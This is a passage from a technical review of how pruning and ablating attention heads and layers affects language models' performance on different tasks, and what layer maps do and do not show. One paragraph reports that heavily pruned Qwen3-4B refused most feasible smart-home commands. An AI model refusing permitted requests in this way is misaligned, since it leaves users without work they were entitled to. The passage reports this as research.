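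These figures are hard to reconcile. Two rankings that agreed that well about the top 30% but were otherwise unrelated would have a correlation of about 0.4, yet without examples in the prompt the correlation was 0.13. Pruning tests the overlap more directly. Pruning by ReCoRD's ranking barely hurt performance on the other two tasks when up to 50% of heads were removed, but performance had dropped sharply once 70% were removed. With five examples in the prompt, the drop disappeared. The tasks seem to share many dispensable heads, and how much they share the essential ones depends on the prompt.

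A ranking of heads averaged over all 14 tasks also worked about as well for MathQA as the ranking made for MathQA itself. But OPT-66B scored only 20–26% on this five-option test, where guessing would score about 20%, so there was little accuracy to lose. The averaged ranking worked less well on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage. None of the 14 tasks needed a long written solution, so the study can't show whether GSM8K relies on the same heads.

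### What the shared heads do

Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, are obvious candidates for shared heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that they drive in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Bansal and colleagues found that induction heads overlapped with the important heads in OPT-66B, but they didn't claim a causal link.

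In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function-vector" heads, whose output carries a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". To find function-vector heads, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output with its average from correct examples. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's score.

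Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score barely overlapped with the top 2% by function-vector score, but heads of one kind tended to score fairly high on the other measure too. Removing induction heads can therefore remove some function-vector heads by accident. To avoid this, they removed each kind while protecting the top heads of the other, and replaced the removed heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy on 19 tasks about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still hurt it a great deal.

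The earlier work on induction heads had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap was narrower in larger models.

Induction heads and function-vector heads both serve many tasks, and they occupy similar parts of the network. Induction heads tend to be in the early-middle layers, and function-vector heads slightly higher. Several function-vector heads started out as induction heads earlier in training. A task's important heads may therefore lie in the middle layers because that is where the model infers the task from the prompt, whatever the task is.

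### Specialised parts in newer models

Recent studies have found more specialised heads, but not in every model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts heads by their apparent role in logic problems, such as retrieving facts or passing information on. In Qwen3, removing the heads with a given role hurt accuracy much more than removing heads with no role. In Llama 3.1, removing eight heads of any role did about as much harm as removing more, so the roles weren't clearly separate. Mistral did badly even when the removed heads had no role.

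The relevant layers also differ between models. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads involved in combining rules cluster in the middle layers of one model, while the related signals in Qwen3-14B are spread over a wider range of depths.

Specialisation may be easier to see in individual neurons than in whole attention heads. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the neurons most important to each of 46 tasks in six models, then testing the models on the other 45 tasks. Removing neurons important for a language task lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on other kinds of task by less than 0.5%. Among the most important neurons, only those for language were found in the early layers.

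The models also made grammatical mistakes without their language neurons but largely kept their ability to reason, whereas without the neurons for physical reasoning they wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions. This resembles a double dissociation in the strict sense, though the description of the errors comes from reading samples of the output. Tasks in such a model could still share most of their attention heads, with the specialised neurons processing the information those heads bring together.

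## Why generated answers fail before multiple-choice answers

Another possible explanation for many differences between tasks is the form of the answer. In HellaSwag a model compares four continuations, while in GSM8K it writes a solution one token at a time. As more of a model is pruned, it may lose the ability to write a solution long before it loses the ability to choose between given answers. This would also explain why Song and colleagues found that removing middle layers hurt MMLU scores only when the model had to write its answer. If so, the position of a task's important heads may matter less than how the model has to answer.

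He and colleagues also gave written tests to the pruned versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct that had kept most of their multiple-choice scores. None had recovery training, and the scores are in percent:

| Test | Intact | Without eight attention sublayers | Without eight feed-forward sublayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five multiple-choice tests, average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| NQ-Open, factual questions | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
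| NarrativeQA, questions about stories | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Five generation tests, average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

Guessing would average about 40% on the multiple-choice tests and close to zero on the generation tests, but the contrast remains after correcting for this. Without the feed-forward sublayers, the model kept 83% of its margin over chance on multiple choice and only 4% of its generation score. Without the attention sublayers, it kept all of its multiple-choice margin and 59% of its generation score. The HumanEval row adds little evidence because the intact model solved only about eight of the 164 problems.

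### From changed scores to changed probabilities

He and colleagues trace the problem to the last step of the model's calculation, where softmax turns raw output scores (logits) into probabilities. Let $z_i$ be the intact model's logit for token *i*, $\Delta z_i$ the change that pruning causes, and *T* the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours high-scoring tokens. Writing $X_i = \Delta z_i/T$, the probabilities before and after pruning are

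$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{X_i}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{X}]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is an average over all tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. A standard measure of how far *q* has moved from *p* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(*p*/*q*) with the same weights. Substituting *q* gives

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = -\mathbb{E}_p[X] + \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{X}]$$

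When the changes are small, the last term is approximately $\mathbb{E}_p[X] + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}_p(X)$. The averages cancel, which leaves

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \frac{\text{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

Raising every logit by the same amount therefore leaves the token probabilities unchanged. The probabilities change only when the logits change by different amounts, and differences among the tokens that were already likely matter most.

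Suppose a model is about to write a number, the temperature is 1, and only three tokens are possible:

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | −0.2 | 41% |
| 12 | 40% | +0.2 | 49% |
| 48 | 10% | 0 | 10% |

The weighted average change is −0.02 and the variance is 0.0356, so the formula gives a divergence of 0.0178, close to the exact value of 0.0179. The divergence is small, but the most likely token has changed from 24 to 12. If the original probabilities had been 90%, 8% and 2%, the same changes would have left 24 far ahead, at 86%.

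The formula closely matched the divergence that He and colleagues measured when they removed single attention sublayers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They also found that removing a sublayer left the model's hidden vectors and logits similar but changed its probabilities much more. They conclude that softmax amplifies the change.

The claim that softmax "amplifies" the changes from pruning is questionable, because softmax never changes the order of the tokens. A model that always writes its top-scoring token would write the same thing without softmax. A simpler reading is that a similarity score computed over roughly 150,000 logits mostly reflects tokens the model would never write. The probabilities give nearly all the weight to the few tokens it might write, so they show changes that were already present in the logits.

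### How a choice among four options can survive

A multiple-choice test usually compares only the logits of the option letters. Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 5.0, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, and pruning lowers them to 1.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The correct answer, A, still has the highest logit of the four, so the test counts the answer as correct. But if an irrelevant token kept its logit of 4.5, a model generating text freely would now produce that token instead of A.

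He and colleagues found something like this in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with eight attention sublayers removed. The probabilities of the top tokens changed a great deal, but the best-scoring option letter often stayed the same. They add that the letters were mostly unlikely tokens to begin with, and that unlikely tokens shifted less. The smaller shift is nearly automatic, since a tiny probability has little room to fall, so the order of the letters is more useful evidence.

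Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested the idea more directly by asking the same questions in different formats. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and gave it questions about short passages in nine languages. As a share of the accuracy that each format had to lose, the average drops were:

- 0.21 when the model wrote its answer with no options shown
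- 0.10 when it saw four options but still had to write the answer
- 0.05 when Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four options

Of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model could answer about 28% only when given choices. On these questions, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among all possible tokens. Pruning cut accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always wrote its top token, but when it sampled ten answers per question, the share of questions with at least one right answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

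The effect was much weaker in English than in Swahili, with written accuracy falling by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. It also didn't appear in the smaller Qwen3 models, whose multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as their written accuracy. Pruning can therefore also lower multiple-choice accuracy substantially. Removing attention from the bottom eight layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B reduced it to chance.

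Having four options to choose from also doesn't help a pruned model much if it must write out its reasoning first. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pruned about 25% of Qwen3-8B's parameters, all from feed-forward sublayers, and ran the model in its "thinking" mode. On GPQA, a four-option science exam, pruning with Wanda reduced accuracy from 54.5% to 26.8%, about chance level.

### Errors that build up

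A written answer also gives a model many chances to go wrong. *ShortGPT* (2024) offered this as a guess after removing a quarter of the layers from two 7-billion-parameter models reduced their scores on XSUM, the news summarisation task, to nearly zero. The simplest version of the argument supposes that each token is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens contains no error is then

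$$(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1%, this is 99% for one token, 37% for 100 tokens and 13% for 200.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that the formula is reliable only if errors are independent, which is doubtful because each token depends on the ones before it. One mistake can cause several more, or the model can correct it a sentence later. Many changes in wording are also harmless.

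He et al. describe how pruning errors spread during generation. Pruning alters the calculation at the current position, and attention adds errors from the altered vectors at earlier positions. With a fixed prompt, those earlier positions at least contain the same words for both models. Once the pruned model writes a different token, its attention heads process a different text, and the two models can diverge further at every step. On a GSM8K-style problem, the intact and pruned models were similar at the first step and much less similar after a few more.

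Part of that drift may be harmless. If one model begins with "In April" and the other with "Natalia sold", their predictions for the next word will differ even if both reach the right answer. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by having both models predict each next token of the same text, written by the intact model. The predictions still diverged, even though earlier differences could not build up, and the worst-affected fifth of tokens accounted for about 82% of the total divergence.

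This suggests a different reason why long answers fail. Pruning does little harm to most tokens, but a long solution is more likely to contain some of the few it badly damages. Jiang and colleagues then gave those tokens more weight when choosing which parts of the model to prune. On AIME, a competition mathematics exam, Qwen3-8B scored 61% intact, 2% after ordinary pruning with Wanda and 26% after the reweighted version, before any recovery training. The reweighted version also used written solutions, while the ordinary one used only prompts, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement.

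Many correct solutions remain possible after light pruning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ShortOPD*, removed four of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and sampled up to 64 answers to each problem:

| Task | One attempt | At least one right in 64 | Intact model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.0% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| MATH500 | 17.7% | 58.6% | 89.4% |
| HumanEval | 2.7% | 20.1% | 75.0% |

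The GSM8K result fits the idea that pruning makes good answers less likely without eliminating them, although comparing 64 attempts with one favors the pruned model. On HumanEval, most of the lost ability did not return even with repeated attempts.

Answer length alone doesn't explain which tasks suffer. In He and colleagues' results, removing the eight attention sublayers left 75% of the original score on both GSM8K and NQ-Open, even though a GSM8K solution can run to a hundred tokens or more and an NQ-Open answer is usually a few words. Very long reasoning may be even more fragile. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even one layer from s1.1-7B, a model trained to reason at length, often substantially lowered its score on the 2024 AIME exam, and that almost every layer mattered.

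### A one-step task that needs attention

Text retrieval involves no writing, so it should be about as robust as multiple choice. A retrieval model turns each text into a single vector and ranks documents by how closely their vectors match the query's. When He et al. removed eight feed-forward sublayers from E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral trained for retrieval, its average score on 13 collections fell from 58.9 to 56.8. Removing eight attention sublayers instead lowered the score to 53.4.

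Retrieval held up better than generation, but it depended more on the attention sublayers than on the feed-forward sublayers, the reverse of the pattern on Mistral's other tests. The difference becomes much larger with heavier pruning. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2025) reports retrieval scores of 59.1 for the intact model, 24.7 without 16 feed-forward sublayers and 2.7 without 16 attention sublayers. The number of parameters removed can't explain this, since the 16 attention sublayers held far fewer.

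The form of the answer can't explain the difference either, because both versions had to produce the same kind of answer in one step. Lei and colleagues argue that retrieval has to gather the meaning of a whole text into one vector, which only attention can do. A model can often predict the next word from nearby words. The same reliance on attention separates tasks with paired texts from tasks with single texts.

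Training the model for retrieval after pruning removed most of the gap. Lei and colleagues started from an ordinary Mistral-7B and scored 56.1 with the full model, 55.3 without 16 feed-forward sublayers and 53.7 without 16 attention sublayers.

### Damage to a single digit

The one-token sums are the strongest evidence that the difficulty of writing out an answer is not the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on them after Shrestha and colleagues removed a layer near its middle. They considered only the digits 0 to 9 as possible answers, so each sum was in effect a multiple-choice question with ten options. Neither a build-up of earlier mistakes nor an irrelevant word in place of the answer could have caused the drop.

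With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy on the sums averaged 29% across three model families, compared with about 10% for guessing. The intact Llama scored only about 60%, so some of its correct answers may have been marginal enough for a small change to make them wrong. Even so, the form of the answer doesn't explain the loss, and the layer that Shrestha and colleagues removed made a clear difference.

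Written solutions show the same weakness. Without layer 23, Qwen set up the right division but got the wrong number. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether repetitive text could explain the failures. The text stayed largely intact when they removed layers around those whose loss hurt Qwen and Llama most on maths and code. By contrast, Mistral without layer 24 kept generating text after giving a valid answer, but its scores didn't fall.

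Removing one layer usually did little harm to summaries, even though they are also generated. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that summarising needs fewer specialised skills than arithmetic or code. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they cut 29.5% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's parameters by narrowing its layers instead of removing them. Its GSM8K score fell from 88.0% to 2.8%. Another language model rated its summaries on a scale of 1 to 10, and their average rating fell only from 8.8 to 7.0.

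Pruning sometimes damages summaries badly, however. When Zhang and colleagues removed nine whole layers from the same model, the rating fell to 1.1. Shrestha and colleagues removed just the top two layers of Llama and retrained it, and the model kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its XSUM score. Mistral usually kept less than a tenth of its XSUM score after losing a quarter of its layers, even with retraining. A model that writes a good summary and then fails to stop would score badly on XSUM, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model can no longer summarise. But these results rule out any simple ranking that treats summarisation as the kind of generation that is safe from pruning.

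### What recovery training restores

If pruning only made writing unstable, further training might be expected to steady it. Shrestha and colleagues removed eight of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, had the intact model answer about 90,000 varied prompts, and fine-tuned the pruned model on those answers. The pruned model then kept these shares of the intact scores:

| Test | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
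| Seven multiple-choice tests, average | 90% |
| GSM8K | 76% |
| XSUM | 75% |
| HumanEval+, a stricter HumanEval | 63% |
| MBPP+, a stricter MBPP | 39% |
| Four generation tests, average | 63% |

The 90% figure overstates how much the pruned model kept, because guessing earns about a third of the marks on the multiple-choice tests. The model kept roughly 84% of its average margin above guessing. This is still well above 63%, but much of the difference comes from the two code tests.

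Shrestha and colleagues also trained a pruned Llama for one task, fine-tuning all its weights on nearly 54,000 GSM8K solutions written by the intact model. This raised its score from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. They see this as a sign that the ability is hard to restore even in favourable conditions. But a higher score is possible, because the Llama trained on varied prompts had also lost eight layers and reached 60.1%.

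The training method also matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues removed nine of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 36 layers, which left it with a score of 1.1% on GSM8K. They then trained it to match the intact model's probabilities for each next token. Training on a fixed set of texts raised the score to 29.3%, while training on texts the pruned model had just written raised it to 62.7%. This is good evidence that the build-up of errors matters, since only the second method gives the model practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

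The benefit of that training didn't carry over well from one subject to another. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the maths problems in the training set with more code and general prompts, the GSM8K score was only 8.0%, while the rating for summaries fell only from 7.9 to 7.2. When they removed the code prompts instead, the HumanEval score was 0.6%. These models therefore seem to have lost abilities specific to maths and code as well as a general ability to write, since training on any subject should have improved the general ability.

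Answer form and the build-up of errors explain why one exam can give such different results under different scoring methods, and why training on a model's own text helps so much. They don't explain the failed one-digit sums or the subject-specific recovery, which damage to particular skills explains better. The position of the pruned layers may also matter, since only some layers seem to affect arithmetic much. Both kinds of damage probably occur together on a task such as GSM8K, and we can't separate their effects using the final score.

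### Specific details and general intent

Commands for household devices let researchers compare parts of a single written answer. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned four Qwen models, fine-tuned them again and tested them on more than 19,500 requests. For "dim the bedroom light to 50", the model must name the device (the bedroom light), operation (set), argument (brightness) and value (50).

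At 50% pruning, the models without a mixture-of-experts design lost this much accuracy on each part, on average:

| General part | Loss | Specific part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 21.1 points | Device | 24.2 points |
| Argument | 14.5 points | Value | 20.7 points |

The models lost the details of a request sooner than its general intent. All four parts belong to the same short command, so the difference between generating an answer and choosing one can't explain this. Errors accumulating during generation don't explain it well either, because the command in this example names the device before the operation, yet accuracy fell more on the device.

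The researchers explain the difference by saying that operations and arguments come from a small set that recurs throughout the training data, while the model has to find the right device and value in the request and the description of the home. This fits the idea that the model loses information from the context. But the difference could equally arise because a damaged model can guess a common operation more easily than one device among many. The result for values also depends on the measure. When the researchers used F1, the losses on values and arguments were almost the same in the two datasets for which they give figures, but devices still lost clearly more than operations.

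Heavy pruning also made the models refuse too often. The intact Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of the requests it could have carried out. With half of it pruned, it refused 56.2% or 80.8% of them, depending on the pruning method. The version that refused most also refused 99.9% of the impossible requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test of only impossible requests.

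## What the position of important heads does not show

When the heads that a task needs most cluster in certain layers, it is tempting to treat this as a description of how the model does the task. For the maths problems in GSM8K, the argument might run like this:

1. Removing certain heads ruins the model's GSM8K score.
2. So those heads carry out the mathematical reasoning.
3. So the layers where they cluster are where the model reasons.
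4. So mathematical reasoning is a deep kind of task, unlike HellaSwag, which mostly needs early layers.

Each conclusion needs evidence that the previous line doesn't provide. Even the first observation needs careful interpretation, because a score can drop sharply for reasons that have little to do with what the heads contributed.

### What replaces a missing head

Masking a head can do damage just by giving later layers unfamiliar inputs, since zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines attention heads in reasoning models, splits the output of head *h* at position *t* into its average and its deviation from that average on input *x*:

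$$o_{h,t}(x) = \mu_{h,t} + \delta_{h,t}(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the head's average output and the deviation from that average. Mean ablation keeps the average and removes only the deviation, which depends on the input. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a different input, so later layers receive a realistic value with the wrong information in it.

Suppose a head outputs 101 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 99 when it is plural:

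| Replacement | What later layers receive | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A value unlike any they met in training |
| Mean | 100 | Singular and plural look the same |
| Resampled | 99 or 101 | The signal is often wrong |

A large drop after zeroing this head might mean only that the later layers rely on the constant 100. Some heads do have nearly constant outputs. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a small model that continues number sequences. Replacing the outputs of its first-layer heads with averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so those outputs can't depend much on the input.

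The choice of ablation method can change which parts of a model seem necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting a model down to the components it needs for one task. With zero ablation, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well, probably because setting even an irrelevant component's output to zero can disturb the relevant components above it.

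In other cases, it hardly matters whether heads are zeroed or their outputs are replaced with averages. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two methods lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by about the same amount when applied to the five heads most important to that task. The small difference could be noise.

The marker at the start of the text is the same for every input, so a head's output there carries no information about the text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) therefore leaves that output alone and replaces only the outputs at other positions.

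Replacing a head's output with zero is the right way to simulate pruning, because a deleted head contributes nothing. Researchers go wrong when they treat the resulting drop in performance as a measure of the information the head supplied. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation but concludes only that the model performs worse when the heads are removed completely.

A programming mistake can also invalidate the test. The output matrix spreads each head's output over the whole vector that the attention sublayer returns, so zeroing a slice of that vector removes part of every head's contribution instead of one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this faulty method with correct ablation on a copying task. The head scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

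### Needing a head is not the same as the head doing the task

If the drop is real and doesn't depend on the replacement value, the task requires the heads, but they may do something far more general. For instance, nearly everything Llama-3.1-8B does relies on its earliest layers, and the heads in Qwen3-8B's last layer may only help it choose the next token.

Research on facts shows more clearly how a late component can be necessary without holding the relevant information. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, studied how three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters complete sentences such as "Tiger Woods plays the sport of". They distinguish two stages:

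- In the lookup stage, certain feed-forward sublayers add information about the athlete's sport to the vectors at the athlete's name.
- In the extraction stage, later heads and feed-forward sublayers move that information to the end of the sentence and turn it into an answer.

Blocking either the lookup stage or the extraction stage ruins the answer, so a method that measures only the effect on the output can't distinguish them. Guo and colleagues expected such methods to favour the extraction stage, because many facts share it while lookup is more spread out. When they edited the parts those methods had selected, the extraction components did change more than the lookup components.

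The attention patterns of important heads don't show what those heads do either. Prasanna and colleagues examined the BERT heads that survived pruning in all five copies fine-tuned for a task. They sorted the heads' attention maps into types, such as attention to neighbouring words or to punctuation, and treated irregular maps as the most likely to reflect complex linguistic relations. Surviving in every copy had almost no correlation with having an irregular map (0.015, or 0.025 after allowing for the size of the vectors being combined). Many of the surviving heads attended to the previous or next word.

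This means that surviving pruning is poor evidence that a head has a specialised role. The surviving heads may still do something linguistic, because the sorting was automatic and imperfect, and several heads with simple patterns might do something complex together.

### Where the heads are and where the work happens

As Llama's layer 18 illustrated, a layer profile based on heads misses the work of the feed-forward sublayers. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned BERT for QNLI, the feed-forward sublayers in layers 5 to 9 survived in all five copies, but the first, second, sixth and eighth layers kept the most heads. Neither pattern alone would show where BERT does QNLI. BERT also needed more heads when Prasanna and colleagues removed feed-forward sublayers as well, which suggests that heads matter more when there is less other processing to rely on.

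Even a map that includes every component may not identify the best place to change the model's behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They located each fact with causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record its hidden vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject, here "the Space Needle", so that it no longer gives the right answer.
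3. Copy some of the recorded vectors into the noisy run and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

If *p* is the probability of the right answer, the tracing effect is

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

For the Space Needle, the normal probability was 0.923 and the noisy one was 0.001. If restoring the vectors around one layer raised the noisy probability to 0.47, that layer's tracing effect would be about 0.51.

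Hase and colleagues then edited the feed-forward weights of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to make it give a chosen false answer. If facts are best edited where they are stored, edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited this way, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

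Those percentages partly reflect a ceiling. The main editing method, ROME, achieved average success above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the ceiling can't fully explain them. With other editing methods and goals, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added about 3 points even when Hase and colleagues made the editing problem as similar to tracing as they could.

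*Does Localization Inform Editing?* proposes that many layers could store a fact and some happen to, so an edit elsewhere can override the stored information. The paper concludes that causal tracing addresses a different question from where to intervene, not that the method is wrong. The tests covered only short factual prompts, so the result may not hold for other kinds of task.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to those heads made the model more truthful, but doing the same to 16 random heads usually didn't. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

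But the advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the corrections instead of calculating them with a simple formula. Correcting random heads then often worked as well as correcting the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning attention throughout the model. Of the 24 heads they tried one at a time, five were each enough on their own. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

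This experiment undermines the common argument that a behaviour must be located in certain heads because changing them changes the behaviour. It doesn't show that ablation scores are meaningless, because a trained correction can add information that the head never supplied, while pruning can only remove information.

Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that locating facts by their effect on the output often helps no more than updating the whole model. But they found that restricting edits to the lookup layers did help. The edited models were less likely to reveal the old answer in a multiple-choice question, and they relearned less of the old information when retrained on half of the edited facts. Guo and colleagues used the same number of parameters for each method of choosing where to edit, so the size of the edited region can't explain the benefit.

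So location can be useful when researchers know what the located part does, but even then it may not be enough. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a paper on making models forget information, describes a controlled test in which researchers accurately identified the relevant parameters, but the location of those parameters didn't predict where an intervention would work best.

### Whether BERT processes language in a fixed order

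The last conclusion, that some tasks are deep and others shallow, resembles an older claim about BERT. Tenney and colleagues reported that BERT works in the same order as a traditional language-processing pipeline: it identifies parts of speech first, then phrases and grammatical links, then the roles words play in an event, and finally which words refer to the same thing.

One of their two measures was the centre of the layer weights, described earlier. The other used a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_l is the improvement from adding layer *l*, the expected layer is

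$$E = \frac{\sum_l l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l}$$

For example, a task whose score rises by 6 points at layer 2, 3 points at layer 5 and 1 point at layer 20 has an expected layer of 4.7, even though most of the improvement comes at layer 2.

Tenney and colleagues described their work more cautiously than many later summaries do. They called it exploratory and warned that finding information in a layer doesn't show how the model uses it. They also found sentences that didn't follow the usual order of stages. For "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers reading BERT's vectors first labeled Toronto a city. They switched to a sports team only after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked", so information from a supposedly later stage seems to have corrected an earlier one.

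*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examines the published numbers. The expected layer correlated at 0.93 with the traditional order, but the centre of the layer weights correlated at only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks. For every task, the largest single improvement came in the first four of BERT-large's 24 layers.

They also found that tasks late in the pipeline tend to have improvements spread over many layers, which by itself gives a task a high expected layer. If the improvement were equal in all 24 layers, the expected layer would be 12.5, far above that of a task resolved mostly in the first few. A later expected layer may therefore mean only that the improvement is less concentrated, and Niu and colleagues argue that the data fit parallel processing throughout the network as well as they fit a pipeline.

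They then built their own classifier, which could weight the layers differently for each sentence, and ran it with 20 random seeds on ten other tasks. The classifier tended to rely on lower layers for simple properties such as sentence length. The rank correlation between layer and traditional order was 0.50 over all ten tasks, but fell to 0.13 when they compared only grammar and meaning. The most heavily weighted layer also varied between sentences within a task, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 2.4 layers.

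This reanalysis has weaknesses too. It counts tense and whether the subject is singular or plural as "meaning", though Niu and colleagues accept a reviewer's point that these are arguably grammar. If so, the mislabeling would lower the correlation even if BERT did follow the order. Classifier weights also show only indirectly what BERT does. Still, the pipeline is at best one reading of the evidence.

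### Distance can look like depth

A task may seem to rely on deeper layers because its examples involve words that are far apart. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) measured the distance between the first and last word needed for each prediction. For several tasks, including grammatical links, the expected layer rose as the data included examples with longer distances.

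Invented numbers show how this can mislead. Suppose these are the expected layers for two tasks:

| Task | Short distances | Long distances |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 3 | 6 |
| Recognising names | 4 | 7 |

Grammatical links come earlier than names at both distances. But if 80% of the links are long and 80% of the names are short, links average 5.4 and names average 4.6, which reverses the order. Slobodkin and colleagues found that BERT's results for these two tasks could reverse in the same way.

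Giving pairs of tasks the same mix of distances made the gap between their expected layers more than 50 times as large in one case and 86% smaller in another. Choosing the mix freely for each task could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks, about 4% of the 5,040 conceivable rankings. So the order isn't arbitrary, but it can't be attributed to the type of task without controlling for distance.

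The same problem could affect comparisons of pruning. MNLI requires a model to connect words in different sentences, and a GSM8K solution can depend on a number from much earlier in the text, so differences in their layer profiles might come from distance instead of from entailment or arithmetic. A task that is "deep" in one model also may not be deep in another. Key-value retrieval depended on certain middle layers in an early LLaMA but mainly on the first few in a later one.

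### How much the maps change between copies

A map of important heads is even less useful as a description of a task if it changes with each training run. *Picking the Underused Heads* compares maps from three copies of BART, an encoder-decoder model, which were trained with different random seeds and learning rates to summarise conversations. The maps differed, though some heads had consistently high or low scores. The researchers averaged the maps before using them.

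Prasanna and colleagues give enough detail to estimate how much is stable. On QNLI, pruning kept an average of 85 of BERT's 144 heads. If each copy had kept its heads at random, about ten heads would have survived in all five copies and about two in none. These are the actual numbers:

| Heads | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Survived in all five copies | 10 | 31 |
| Survived in some copies | 132 | 96 |
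| Survived in none | 2 | 17 |

Some heads are consistently useful or dispensable for this task, but whether the other two thirds were pruned depended on the copy. Averaging over the five copies would hide this variation and make the positions of important heads seem more definite than any single copy supports.

The overlap between tasks is also hard to interpret. In both MRPC and QQP, the model judges whether two texts mean the same thing, yet the heads kept for MRPC overlapped more with those kept for MNLI (64 heads) than with those kept for QQP (52). Prasanna and colleagues take this as a sign that overlap doesn't depend on the type of task. But pruning kept more heads for MNLI than for QQP, so a larger overlap with MNLI is expected by chance. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 59 and 49 heads, only slightly fewer than the observed overlaps.

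The unfavourable sets described earlier consisted mainly of parts that pruning had rejected, yet after retraining they averaged 0.67 on nine GLUE tasks, about the same as older recurrent networks. Sets of the same size that started from random weights averaged 0.52, so the rejected parts must have contained something useful from pretraining. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the good results are due more to how easy the GLUE tasks are than to linguistic knowledge in those parts.

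Training can also change which parts are important. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, repeatedly measured how much each connection between weight matrices affected the output, and added up the changes since the start of training. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving feed-forward sublayers, even on a task where accuracy was above 85% from the beginning.

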